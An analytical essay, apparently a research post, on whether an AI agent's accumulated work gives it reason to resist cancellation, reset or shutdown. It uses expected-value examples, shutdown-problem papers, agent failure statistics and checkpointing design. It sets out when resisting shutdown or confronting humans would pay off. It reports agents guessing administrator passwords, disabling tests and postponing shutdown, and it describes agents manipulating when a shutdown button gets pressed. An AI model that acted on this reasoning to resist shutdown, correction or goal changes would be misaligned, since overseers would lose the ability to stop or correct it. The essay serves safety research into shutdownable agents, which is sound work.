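After eight hours, the agent has produced a net 40 units, which no interruption can take away because the customers already have their answers. The remaining two hours are worth 10 units. A cancellation at hour t forfeits 50 − 5t units, so the loss falls as the agent works. A full reset only causes a delay, since the agent has nothing to redo. If this agent resisted interruption more strongly at hour eight than at hour one, the value of its remaining work could not explain the increase.

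The loss shrinks because the shift has a fixed end. If the agent answers questions indefinitely and its prospects stay the same, it loses as much from a cancellation in the thousandth hour as in the first. The loss would grow only if the agent got better at the job over time, perhaps by building up notes on the customers, and then the notes would be the progress at risk.

Many tasks fall between these two patterns. Suppose the report comes in two parts, each worth 50 units on delivery, and the agent delivers the first at hour five. That delivery reduces the loss from a cancellation from 75 units to 25, because the user has the first part and the second still needs five hours of work. The loss then rises to 40 at hour eight, compared with 90 for the undivided report. Someone who expects to have to stop an agent could therefore reduce what the agent has to lose by asking for usable results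 along the way.

### What the agent is working for

The figure of 90 also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose the user cancels at hour eight after finding that a similar report already exists. The user means to cancel and has no more use for the report.

If the agent's goal is simply to complete reports, it still loses 90 units. If its goal is to give its *principal* (the person it works for) what they want, the finished report is now worth nothing to it. Continuing would only lose it 10 units, so the cancellation leaves it 10 units better off. Its eight hours of progress no longer give it any reason to continue.

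*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) turns this idea into a simple model. A robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what she wants. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for her. The robot therefore never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

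Suppose that in this model there is an 80% chance the user still wants the report and a 20% chance it is now worthless. If the agent at hour eight carries on regardless, it can expect 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 10 = 70 units. If it leaves its off switch alone, and the user presses the switch exactly when the report is worthless, it can expect 0.8 × 90 = 72 units, so it should leave the switch alone.

People make mistakes, however. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of what the human wants should let her decide only if she is rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the agent is uncertain, whether it should let the human decide depends on how uncertain it is and how often she is wrong.

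Whether the agent does better to leave the switch alone can also depend on progress. Suppose the user mistakenly cancels 5% of the reports they still want, and that a mistaken cancellation is permanent. At the start, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 50 = 38 units, and carrying on regardless is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. At hour eight, leaving the switch alone is worth 68.4 and carrying on is worth 70. Carrying on becomes the better choice after about six hours and forty minutes, because as the task proceeds, a justified cancellation saves fewer hours of useless work and a mistaken one destroys more completed work.

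So an agent that wanted only what its user wanted could still have more reason to avoid interruption as its work accumulated. But the advantage of carrying on is small. It never exceeds 4 units in this example, so a loss of more than 4 units from bypassing the user would remove it. *The Off-Switch Game* leaves out such losses but mentions adding them as a possible extension. A user who could notice the mistake and restart from saved files would also remove most of the problem.

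Private information creates another difficulty, because the best plan can have an AI sometimes bypass its off switch even when it shares the human's payoff exactly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this by dropping the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, while the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. The pair's expected payoff is 1 if the assistant always waits for permission. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant waits only with code for the newer system and runs code for the older one without asking, since the worst result then is a harmless failure.

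Long tasks may produce this kind of private information. After eight hours, the agent might know that the report is nearly done while the user thinks it has barely begun, and the user may cancel to avoid hours of work that are already finished. The agent could correct this by reporting its progress before the user decides. In their model, Garber and colleagues find that the assistant can safely leave the whole decision to the human if it can communicate everything it has observed. But they also find that limited communication can sometimes make the assistant defer less.

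With other goals, an agent's loss from being interrupted doesn't depend on its progress on the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how an agent that earns some reward just for taking steps toward its goal may prefer to stay on and keep taking steps, even if the goal is to shut down. Stopping it would end this reward whether or not it was close to finishing. Researchers are also trying to train agents that lose nothing when interrupted. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* reports initial evidence that a suitable reward function could make advanced agents both useful and neutral about how long they run.

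### When resistance would pay

The condition that Soares and colleagues' model gives for tampering with a shutdown button extends to other interruptions. Resistance pays only if

loss from interruption × chance of success > cost of resisting

The chance of success is the amount by which resisting lowers the probability of the interruption. The downsides of resisting include the effort, any harm to the agent's other goals, and the penalties the agent can expect.

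Suppose the user is about to cancel the report and resisting has a 10% chance of success. Resisting is then worth 5 units at the start of the task and 9 at hour eight, before subtracting any penalty for resisting. If the penalty is 3 units, the agent has reason to resist at either time, and if it is 12, at neither. Progress changes the decision only when the penalty is between 5 and 9 units. With a penalty of 7, the agent would accept a cancellation at the start but resist one at hour eight. An experiment might therefore find no effect of progress because its penalty was outside this range.

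The penalty for resisting an interruption can outweigh any amount of progress. Suppose resistance works half the time, and after a failed attempt the user takes away three future tasks worth 50 units each. The expected penalty is 75 units. The expected gain from resisting is 45 units at hour eight and could never exceed 50, even a minute before the report is finished.

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that might threaten humanity as a whole. Such a system would compare what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from a conflict it might lose, so a lower chance of winning makes conflict less attractive. Shulman therefore suggests narrowing the gap between what a system would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

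Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when confronting humans is better than cooperating for an agent that earns a reward r at every step. Humans shut the agent down with probability p at each step, and the agent discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step. If it cooperates, its expected reward is r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it confronts them, it gives up a one-time amount of reward C to remove the threat of shutdown for good, which leaves it with γr / (1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation yields about 50r and confrontation yields 99r − C, so confrontation is better if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

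That is a strong incentive, partly because Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. But it does not depend on how much work the agent has already done. The formula has no term for the number of steps completed, and the agent's prospects are the same at every step, so the agent should either confront humans immediately or never do so.

How much an agent will give up to avoid an interruption also depends on its patience. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is to discover facts. If it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at the next step to 50 facts now, it will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. As in the customer-service example, what the agent has already produced doesn't affect its choice. More patient agents will give up more, and impatient ones are less useful. Thornley considers training agents to be impatient, but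 says the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering with the shutdown button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

The inequality is hard to apply because an observer who knows only that an agent would lose 90 units can't predict whether it will resist. The observer also needs to know what else the agent could do and what it would give up by doing it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, raises a similar problem. The paper finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that this helps much in predicting what agents will do, because their options can't always be ranked by how much power they give.

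In a task rewarded only at the end, progress may also raise the chance that resistance succeeds, because the agent has to hold off an interruption for less time, one hour at hour nine compared with nine hours at hour one. Suppose the agent keeps working after being asked to stop, and each hour the user has a 50% chance of noticing and shutting it down by force. At hour nine, ignoring the user is worth −5 + ½ × 100 = 45 units. At hour eight it is worth −5 + ½ × 45 = 17.5, and at hour seven 3.75. At hour six the value is negative, so the agent should stop when asked.

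The penalty needed to discourage this behavior rises just as steeply. An added penalty of 24 units whenever the user has to shut the agent down by force is enough to make it stop at hour eight, but at hour nine the penalty would have to exceed 90.

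## Does work already done make finishing more likely or less likely?

The agent in the ten-hour task was certain to finish unless somebody stopped it. Real agents often fail, so their continuation value also depends on their chance of finishing, which can rise or fall as they work. In the three tasks below, success is worth 100 units, each hour of work subtracts 5, and the agent has worked eight hours without finishing.

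### A risky report, a fault search and a puzzle

Suppose that the agent writing the ten-hour report has the same risk of making a fatal error in every hour. If the risk has a *half-life* of ten hours, the agent has a 50% chance of getting through ten hours without such an error. With two hours left, its chance of finishing is 2^(−2/10), or about 87%. The chance is higher only because fewer hours remain, since the agent is as likely to fail in the ninth hour as in the first (6.7%).

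If the agent notices a fatal error at once and stops working, the task is worth about 14 units at the start and 78 at hour eight. A full reset at hour eight therefore lowers the task's value by 64 units, compared with 40 when success was certain, because the agent would have to get through the same eight hours again without a fatal error.

Now suppose that the agent is looking for a fault in a program with ten modules. The fault is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent needs an hour to check a module and repair it if the fault is there. The first check has a 10% chance of success. After eight failures only two modules remain, so the chance for the next check is

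P(fault in module 9 | eight failures) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5

The agent was certain from the start to find the fault, but it now expects to need 1.5 more hours instead of 5.5, so the task's value has risen from 72.5 units to 92.5.

Finally, suppose that the agent is working on a puzzle that has a 50% chance of being solvable. If it is solvable, each hour of work has a 20% chance of solving it. The first hour's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, the same as in the fault search. Eight failures are certain if the puzzle has no solution, and have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.168, if it has one. By Bayes' rule,

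P(solvable | eight failures) = (0.5 × 0.168) / (0.5 × 0.168 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.144

The next hour's chance of success is therefore 0.144 × 0.2, or about 2.9%. The agent should have given up after five failures, when the chance fell to 4.9% and another hour was no longer worth the 5 units it takes. The task was worth 12.7 units at the start and is now worth nothing.

The fault search and the puzzle start with the same chance of success in the first hour, and by hour eight the agent has spent 40 units on each. But a failed check in the fault search leaves fewer places to look, while a failed hour on the puzzle is evidence that there is nothing to find.

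Work on the puzzle may still have produced notes worth protecting. If a reset at hour eight wipes them, the agent will mistake the puzzle for a new one and spend up to five more hours on it. Given what the first eight hours revealed, this second attempt loses about 14 units on average, whereas a cancellation loses nothing. An agent that can decline to start over normally does no worse after a reset than after a cancellation, but this agent has forgotten why it should decline.

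### The Gittins index

In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found a general way to compare uncertain jobs when a scheduler can work on only one at a time. The scheduler gives each job a number, the *Gittins index*, which depends only on that job's present state:

index = the highest value, over all possible stretches of further work, of (chance of finishing within the stretch ÷ expected time spent on it)

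The expected time is shorter than the full stretch if the job might end early. In the standard problem, where the jobs are equally important and all finish eventually, the scheduler minimizes the average wait by always working on the job with the highest index. An agent with a single task can also use the index to decide when to stop. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the index times the value of success exceeds the hourly cost, which here means an index above 0.05.

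| Task | Index at the start | Index at hour eight | Loss from cancellation at the start | At hour four | At hour eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky report | 0.07 | 0.47 | 13.9 | 41.4 | 77.7 |
| Fault search | 0.18 | 0.67 | 72.5 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| Puzzle | 0.10 | 0.03 | 12.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

The *completion rate* is the chance of finishing in the next hour if the agent has not finished yet. As the agent works, the index rises or falls with this rate. Given two fault searches, the agent should stay with whichever it starts, because each check raises that search's index while the other's stays the same. Given two puzzles, it should switch after one failed hour, because the chance of solving the first in the next hour has dropped to 8.9%, while the chance for the other is still 10%. The agent follows the same rule in both cases, though an observer might call it stubborn with the searches and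 fickle with the puzzles.

Many real tasks combine the two patterns. An agent might spend hours looking for a method that may not exist, then find one that takes only two hours of routine work to apply. The agent's continuation value would fall during the search and jump to 90 when it found the method.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The half-life in the report example comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), which uses data on 170 tasks from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human, and estimates an agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fits the data fairly well, which would make the time horizon a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing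 a day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This may be because a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

These hours do not measure the agent's own working time. METR (2026) warns that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, since agents are usually much faster than people at the tasks they can solve. For a real agent, "hour eight" in the report example is better understood as 80% of the way through the task.

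If an AI agent fails at a constant rate, the length of task it completes 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it completes 50% of the time. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth. Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data added a parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and concludes that an agent's failure rate declines during a task.

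Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. If half of all tasks were easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half were hard, with a 50% chance, the average success rate would be 70% on one-hour tasks, 53% on two-hour tasks and about 43% on three-hour tasks. The failure rate would appear to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within every task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

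Zhao tries to separate the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate within a task is constant, two runs of a ten-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a twenty-hour task succeeds. If both succeed more often than that, the extra hours of the longer task must carry more risk than the first ten. Zhao found this pattern for the five most capable models in METR's earlier data release. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

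The method assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. METR never tested the same task at two lengths, so Zhao can't check this. A task's difficulty for agents may instead grow faster than the time it takes humans.

This dispute matters less for interruption than one might expect. Suppose the report still has a 50% chance of success at the start. By hour eight, the chance is 92% with a shape of 0.6, 87% with a constant failure rate, and 78% with a shape of 2, which means a steadily rising failure rate. In each case the agent is much more likely to finish than it was at the start, because most of the task is already done.

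### When errors go unnoticed

All of these figures assume that the agent knows it has not yet failed. Suppose instead that a fatal error in the report shows only when the user reads the finished version. At hour eight the agent has no new evidence about whether it will succeed, so its chance of success is still 50%. The loss from a cancellation still grows, from 0 at the start (50 − 50) to 40 at hour eight (50 − 10), but only because less work remains. If the agent would have noticed one in five fatal errors by hour eight, reaching that point without noticing any raises its chance to about 55%, well below 87%.

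Unnoticed errors seem to be common. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Agents that made a mistake solved the task only 30.5% of the time, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of these runs. In failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct 84.1% of the time.

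Mistakes also tend to come in clusters. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks could explain some of this pattern, since they can cause many mistakes even if one doesn't lead to another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) offers better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. In it, Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, so the models only had to carry out the plan. The models made more mistakes when their own earlier errors were in the context, though letting them think before answering reduced the effect.

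Correlated errors alone would not make long tasks harder. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than linearly with task length and infers that errors are positively correlated across steps. But if the error rate at each step stays the same, correlation leaves more runs with no errors. For example, an agent that fails at each of two steps 10% of the time gets both right 81% of the time when the failures are independent and 90% of the time when they always coincide. The danger is that one mistake raises the error rate at later steps.

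Early mistakes can affect most of the work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs to the point where they went wrong, which was typically 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A language model did the tracing, so the exact figures are uncertain, and a sample of failures can't show how often agents fail.

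If the work already done contains an error like this, a reset might help the agent. Suppose the agent learns at hour eight that its draft has only a 20% chance of being sound. Continuing is worth 20 − 10 = 10 units, while starting again is worth about 14. The agent then has a reason to want the reset, however much work it has put into the draft.

### Predicting which runs will fail

A record of hours worked leaves out much of what an agent's internal state can reveal about its chances of success. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a run would fail. They tested three small language models on a crafting game and a simulated shop, with runs of at most 20 rounds. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the probe rated every failed run riskier than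 every successful one. After one round of the crafting game, the probes scored 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another. Predictions from visible behavior at that point were barely better than chance.

Ruan and colleagues then used the probes to stop runs that looked likely to fail. They set thresholds meant to let 90% of the runs that would have succeeded continue. This cut the amount of generated text by 25% to 60%, depending on the model and task.

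A probe might only be detecting that a task is hard, which would be true before the agent did any work. Wang and colleagues point to other failure-prediction data in which nearly all the comparisons were between runs of different tasks, and early predictions were close to chance among runs of the same task. In one of the shop experiments, the score rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, which suggests the run itself was producing information. But some runs had ended by then, so the two scores cover different sets of runs.

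A probe can find a warning in the model's activations even when the warning has no influence on whether the model continues. A successful probe therefore does not show that the agent uses the information.

### Stopping too late and too early

Coding agents often continue even when they have enough evidence to know they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 software repair tasks and added obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Some obstacles needed outside help, and others went away if the agent tried again. Across eight models, agents that needed outside help collected enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made about 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs used all 80 steps allowed.

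This resembles persisting after many failures, when a forward-looking agent should give up. Trying again might still make sense if extra steps had no downside for the agent, since even a very small chance of success would then be reason enough. That would not excuse guessing administrator passwords or disabling tests, as some agents did after they had enough evidence to stop.

Chen and colleagues attribute the persistence to training that rewards agents for completing tasks. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of work already done, but a second condition makes this effect unlikely to be the main explanation. When they added a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents in both conditions had done almost the same amount of work by the time they had enough evidence, so the difference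 must have come from the new way to stop.

The tool also made a few agents give up too soon. In ten runs, an agent handed over a task with no repair in it, although the obstacle would have disappeared after two failed calls. Nine of these runs came from GPT-5.6 Terra, which never used up its budget even without the tool. An agent that gives up easily does well when the puzzle has no solution, but in a fault search it may stop just before the check that would have succeeded.

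### When the informal claim reverses

As the agent does more work, it has more reason to avoid a cancellation in the risky report and the fault search, but less reason in the puzzle. Whether this changes its behavior depends on the penalty for resisting. Suppose that resisting has a 10% chance of preventing the cancellation and a penalty of 5 units. Before the penalty, resistance in the report is worth 1.4 units at the start and 7.8 at hour eight, so the agent should accept a cancellation early on and resist one later. In the fault search, resistance is worth 7.3 units at the start and 9.3 at hour eight, so the agent should resist at both times. In the puzzle, the agent should never resist.

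An agent that defends its work on the puzzle more strongly after every failure may be giving weight to the hours it has spent. It may also have mistaken the puzzle for something like the fault search, and believe that after eight failures the answer must be close. That belief is wrong, but it is about the future, so an agent that held it would persist without giving any weight to spent work.

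## How much of an agent's work can be saved, and what reason to avoid interruption remains?

In the ten-hour task, a full reset at hour eight sets the agent back 40 units because it destroys everything the agent has produced. Most interruptions destroy less. A language model's parameters stay the same while it works, and each new step depends on the text in its context and on what its tools can reach. Whatever the agent has gained in eight hours is therefore in its files, in the record of its conversation, or with other programs and people, and the loss depends on which of these survive.

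### What survives a stop

Developers call the program that runs an agent a *harness*. It sends text to the model, carries out the model's tool calls, and returns the results. The tools often run in a *container*, an isolated environment that developers can easily create and discard. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service for long tasks. Its engineers at first kept the harness, the files and the session record in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. In the later design, the harness writes each event to an external log, so a replacement harness can read the log and resume from the last event. If a container fails, the model gets an ordinary tool error and can try again in a new container built from a standard recipe.

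A rebuilt container may not include the files the agent wrote in the old one. Coding agents therefore often record their work in Git, a system that keeps successive versions of a project. A *commit* saves a version, which is enough to undo a bad edit. A *push* copies the saved version to another machine, so the work survives if the first machine is lost. For long scientific projects, Anthropic advises having the agent commit and push after every meaningful piece of work.

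Files show what the agent has made, but not always what it was about to do. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines the checkpoints in popular software for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI. Many of these checkpoints keep the conversation, finished outputs and pending steps, but leave out running programs and the agent's workspace, whose files Git can save. A developer may need both kinds of save, and they have to come from the same point in the work. If the files date from hour eight and the conversation from hour seven, the agent may repeat an hour of edits on files that already contain them.

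Even a small record can save a lot of work. The design documents for *NORA* (2026), an agent that does research with spatial data, require a state file that lists the current phase, round, scores and time. Without it, a five-round loop that crashes in round three has to start again from round one. The documents also call for expiry rules. If a checkpoint were treated as stale after 24 hours, as in their example, an agent paused for two days would have to start over.

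Restoring an agent exactly is difficult. *Business Arena* (2026) tests agents that run businesses in a simulated marketplace. A database checkpoint can save the marketplace, but the logs and workspace files alone are not enough to recover the exact state of the harness. Rerunning the recorded steps is not a safe substitute. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for recovery from errors, notes that a replay can diverge from the original, for example when a command depends on the network, so it restores a saved state and checks it before the model acts.

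Running programs and permissions often don't survive an interruption. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, includes messages and pending model actions in its snapshots but leaves out active tasks. A copy of the agent started from a snapshot also loses any permissions that have expired or been revoked. Login details are easier to protect. Anthropic's hosted service keeps them in a vault outside the container, so the agent can keep its access even if the container is lost.

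The table shows what a stop at hour eight might cost the agent in the ten-hour task. The recovery times are only illustrative.

| What the stop destroys | Time to recover | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 0 |
| Edits since the last commit, half an hour ago | 30 minutes | 2.5 |
| The conversation, but not the files | 1 hour | 5 |
| A calculation that had been running for two hours | 2 hours | 10 |
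| Everything | 8 hours | 40 |

### What a summary leaves out

Long tasks often produce more text than fits in the context window. One remedy is *compaction*, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation and the same agent carries on. Another, which Anthropic calls a context reset, is to clear the window and start a fresh agent with a handoff file that describes the state of the work and the next steps. If the handoff file is good, the new agent has little to redo, so the effect is closer to a pause than a reset.

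*Scaling Managed Agents* warns that it is difficult to know which details later steps will need. Suppose the agent spent its third hour discovering that a promising source was unreliable. If the summary lists only the sources it used, the agent may check the rejected one again, which wastes 5 units, or cite it without checking. Either way, it has lost progress even though none of its files have changed. Anthropic's service keeps the full log outside the context window so that the agent can look up earlier events, but this helps only if something prompts the agent to look.

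The fresh agent that takes over at hour eight with all the files intact has a real counterpart. AI Engineer (2026), the website of a developers' conference, describes a harness from Anthropic that turns a vague request into a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script. A coding agent then works on one feature at a time and leaves files for the next session. In a long project of this kind, no single session has done most of the work that an interruption could destroy.

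Anthropic reports that it cleared the context window partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it believed was its context limit, and compaction alone did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so a later harness stopped clearing the window and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Sonnet 4.5 may have been reacting to an approaching loss of context, but it finished early rather than trying to keep going.

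These are developers' accounts of what worked for them. Few published studies seem to measure how well agents resume after losing their context, rather than after the clean pauses that Zou and colleagues tested.

### Actions that a restore cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agent's state but doesn't undo its effects on the rest of the world. Suppose an agent books a flight, crashes, and resumes from a checkpoint saved just before the booking. It has no record of the booking, so it books again. Ordinary software can guard against this by sending an identical request, which the airline's system recognizes as a duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents made different tool calls after a restore, so such checks missed the duplicates. It proposes having a second model compare the meaning of a new call with that of earlier ones before the agent does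 anything irreversible.

Saving more often makes it less likely that an agent will crash after making a booking but before recording it, but can't rule this out. An agent about to take an irreversible step may therefore have a good reason to ask for a short delay, however little work it has done. It no longer has this reason once it has completed and recorded the step.

### How often to save

Saving takes time, so an agent that saves constantly gets less done, and one that saves rarely has more to redo. The standard way to balance the two comes from Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974):

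interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between interruptions)

Suppose each save takes one minute and an interruption that wipes unsaved work comes every eight hours, or 480 minutes, on average. If the agent saves every W minutes, it spends about 480/W minutes saving between interruptions. Each interruption destroys W/2 minutes of work on average, because it is equally likely to come at any point between two saves. The total time lost is smallest when these two amounts are equal, which gives W² = 960, or a save about every 31 minutes.

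| Time between saves | Minutes spent saving per interruption | Minutes of work redone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 48 | 5 | 53 |
| 31 minutes | 15.5 | 15.5 | 31 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 60 | 64 |

Young applied the rule to an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 14.7 hours, and got an interval of 21 minutes between saves. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used the rule for fifty years.

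The formula does not include the length of the task or the amount of work already done. With saves every 31 minutes, an interruption destroys about 15 minutes of work on average, whether the task takes ten hours or a thousand. At 5 units an hour, that is a loss of about 1.3 units, and it can't be much more than 2.6. The thousand-hour task loses more in total because it will have about 125 interruptions instead of one or two. Without any saves, a full reset after 800 hours would set the agent back 4,000 units, assuming the task was still worth redoing.

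If an agent saves regularly, a reset loses only the work done since the last save, however long the agent has been working. Suppose an agent at hour eight could resist a reset with a 10% chance of success. Resistance would be worth 4 units if the agent had saved nothing, but only about 0.13 on average if it saved every 31 minutes, so even a small penalty for resisting would outweigh the benefit. The agent would usually do better to ask for one more minute to save, which takes about 0.08 units of its time. In a test in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), one reason agents gave for postponing a shutdown was that finished work was still unsubmitted. Automatic saving could remove that reason too.

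It would be better not to leave saving entirely to the agent, because an agent with some reason to avoid a reset could leave its files unsaved so that a user who doesn't want to lose the work is less likely to reset it. A harness that records every event automatically, like the one in Anthropic's hosted service, gives the agent less opportunity to do this.

### When the loss starts growing again

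Young assumed that failures occur at random, although he observed that in practice they cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Interruptions by users aren't random either. Their timing affects how often it is best to save, but not the limit on how much work can be lost. An agent that saves every 31 minutes can't lose much more than 31 minutes of work, whenever the interruption comes. This limit depends on other conditions that agents won't always meet.

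Some work can't be saved partway through. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024), discuss programs whose progress a computer can save only at the end of each step. If the agent's report depends on a six-hour calculation that is a single step, the loss from a reset rises by 5 units an hour until it reaches 30, then drops to zero once the agent saves the result. The agent therefore has more reason to avoid a reset the longer it has worked on the step.

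Recovery may also take longer as the work accumulates. Suppose a fresh agent needs one minute to read the record of each hour already worked. It would need eight minutes after eight hours of work, but more than thirteen hours after 800. A summary keeps the reading time short but may leave out something important. Writing the checkpoint can take longer too, though this matters less because the best interval between saves grows only with the square root of the time each save takes. If a save takes four minutes instead of one, the interval doubles to about an hour.

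The interval between saves should also change with the frequency of interruptions. If the user starts to interrupt every two hours instead of every eight, the best interval falls from 31 minutes to about 15, and each interruption loses about half as much work on average. If interruptions become rarer as the task goes on, the agent should save less often, and the average loss per interruption will rise. If the rate is unknown, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues suggest guessing the time between failures, lowering the estimate if a failure comes before the first save, and raising it after several intervals without a failure.

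A more serious problem is a save that doesn't work. Suppose every checkpoint since hour two has omitted a file the agent needs. A reset at hour eight then sends the agent back six hours, a loss of 30 units, and the potential loss keeps growing until someone notices. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues therefore consider checking each checkpoint before storing it. With these checks, an undetected error can spoil only the work done since the last good save.

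An error in the work itself is different. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the decisive mistake typically came early. If the agent made such a mistake before hour two and nobody has noticed, its recent checkpoints and its current draft will all contain it. The mistake has already made the work useless, so a reset does not destroy six hours of good work. A checkpoint from before the mistake may be the most valuable thing the agent has.

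### What saving leaves untouched

Saving doesn't reduce the loss from a cancellation, so even a small chance of one matters. Suppose 10% of stops are cancellations and the rest are resets. The agent's expected loss from a stop is then 5 units at the start of the task. At hour eight, it is 45 units without saves, but about 10 with them. Saving removes most of the increase, but the expected loss is still about twice what it was at the start.

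Saved files also can't protect a goal that somebody replaces. Suppose the user tells the agent at hour eight to plan a conference instead. The agent keeps running and all its files survive, but nobody will finish the report. By the standard of the old goal, this is as bad as a cancellation. The requirements that Thorstad quotes from Soares and colleagues cover this case as well as shutdown, since they include that an agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off.

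If a newer model replaces the agent but keeps the same goal, files and instructions, and finishes the report in one hour instead of two, the result is 5 units better. An agent that cared only about the report would prefer to be replaced.

For a long task, it may be worth arranging a stand-in as well as a backup, because a backup alone doesn't protect deadlines or positions. A second agent could keep a place in a queue or answer a supplier's message while the first is stopped.

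### Compensating the agent for being stopped

Instead of protecting the agent's work, designers could raise the value that the agent assigns to being stopped, as in the shutdown-button model from Soares and colleagues. They analyze this approach under the name *utility indifference*. It adds a correction to the agent's goal, which applies if someone presses the button:

correction = expected value if nobody presses − expected value if someone presses

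In the ten-hour task, the correction has to grow with the agent's progress. If a press cancels the task, the correction should be 50 units at the start and 90 at hour eight. A fixed correction of 70 would be right only at hour four. Before then, the agent would gain by causing a press, and afterward it would gain by preventing one. If the correction always keeps up with the agent's progress, the work already done gives the agent no reason to resist a press.

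But this correction also removes the agent's reason to save its work for a later restart. Since the agent always expects the value it would get if nobody pressed the button, it has reason to plan as though nobody ever will. Each save takes a minute, and the correction already makes up for whatever a reset would destroy. A user who wanted both an indifferent agent and intact files would need automatic saving. The agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to build it into other agents it creates, a weakness that Soares and colleagues acknowledge.

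The correction can also make the agent want the button pressed at particular times. Suppose again that at hour eight there is a 20% chance that the report is now worthless, so carrying on is worth 70 units on average. If the agent can arrange for someone to press the button exactly when the report is worthless, no press means the report is worth finishing. The expected value without a press then rises to 90, and the correction raises the value with a press to 90 too. The agent would therefore sacrifice as much as 20 units for this arrangement, although it is worth only 2 to the user, who avoids two hours of useless work in one case out of five. Decision theorists call this "managing the news."

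### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, meaning how long the agent runs before shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good report to a bad one if it will run for ten hours in either case. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at hour eight and one that ends at hour ten. Given a choice between them, it picks at random.

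An agent can lack a preference between two options without considering them equally good. An agent that values two options equally will prefer either one if it becomes slightly better, which is why the correction in utility indifference has to be exact. Thornley's agent lacks a preference between the shorter and the longer trajectory, so it still chooses between them at random if the finished report is worth 101 units instead of 100, or 1,000. Progress on the report therefore can't make it prefer either trajectory.

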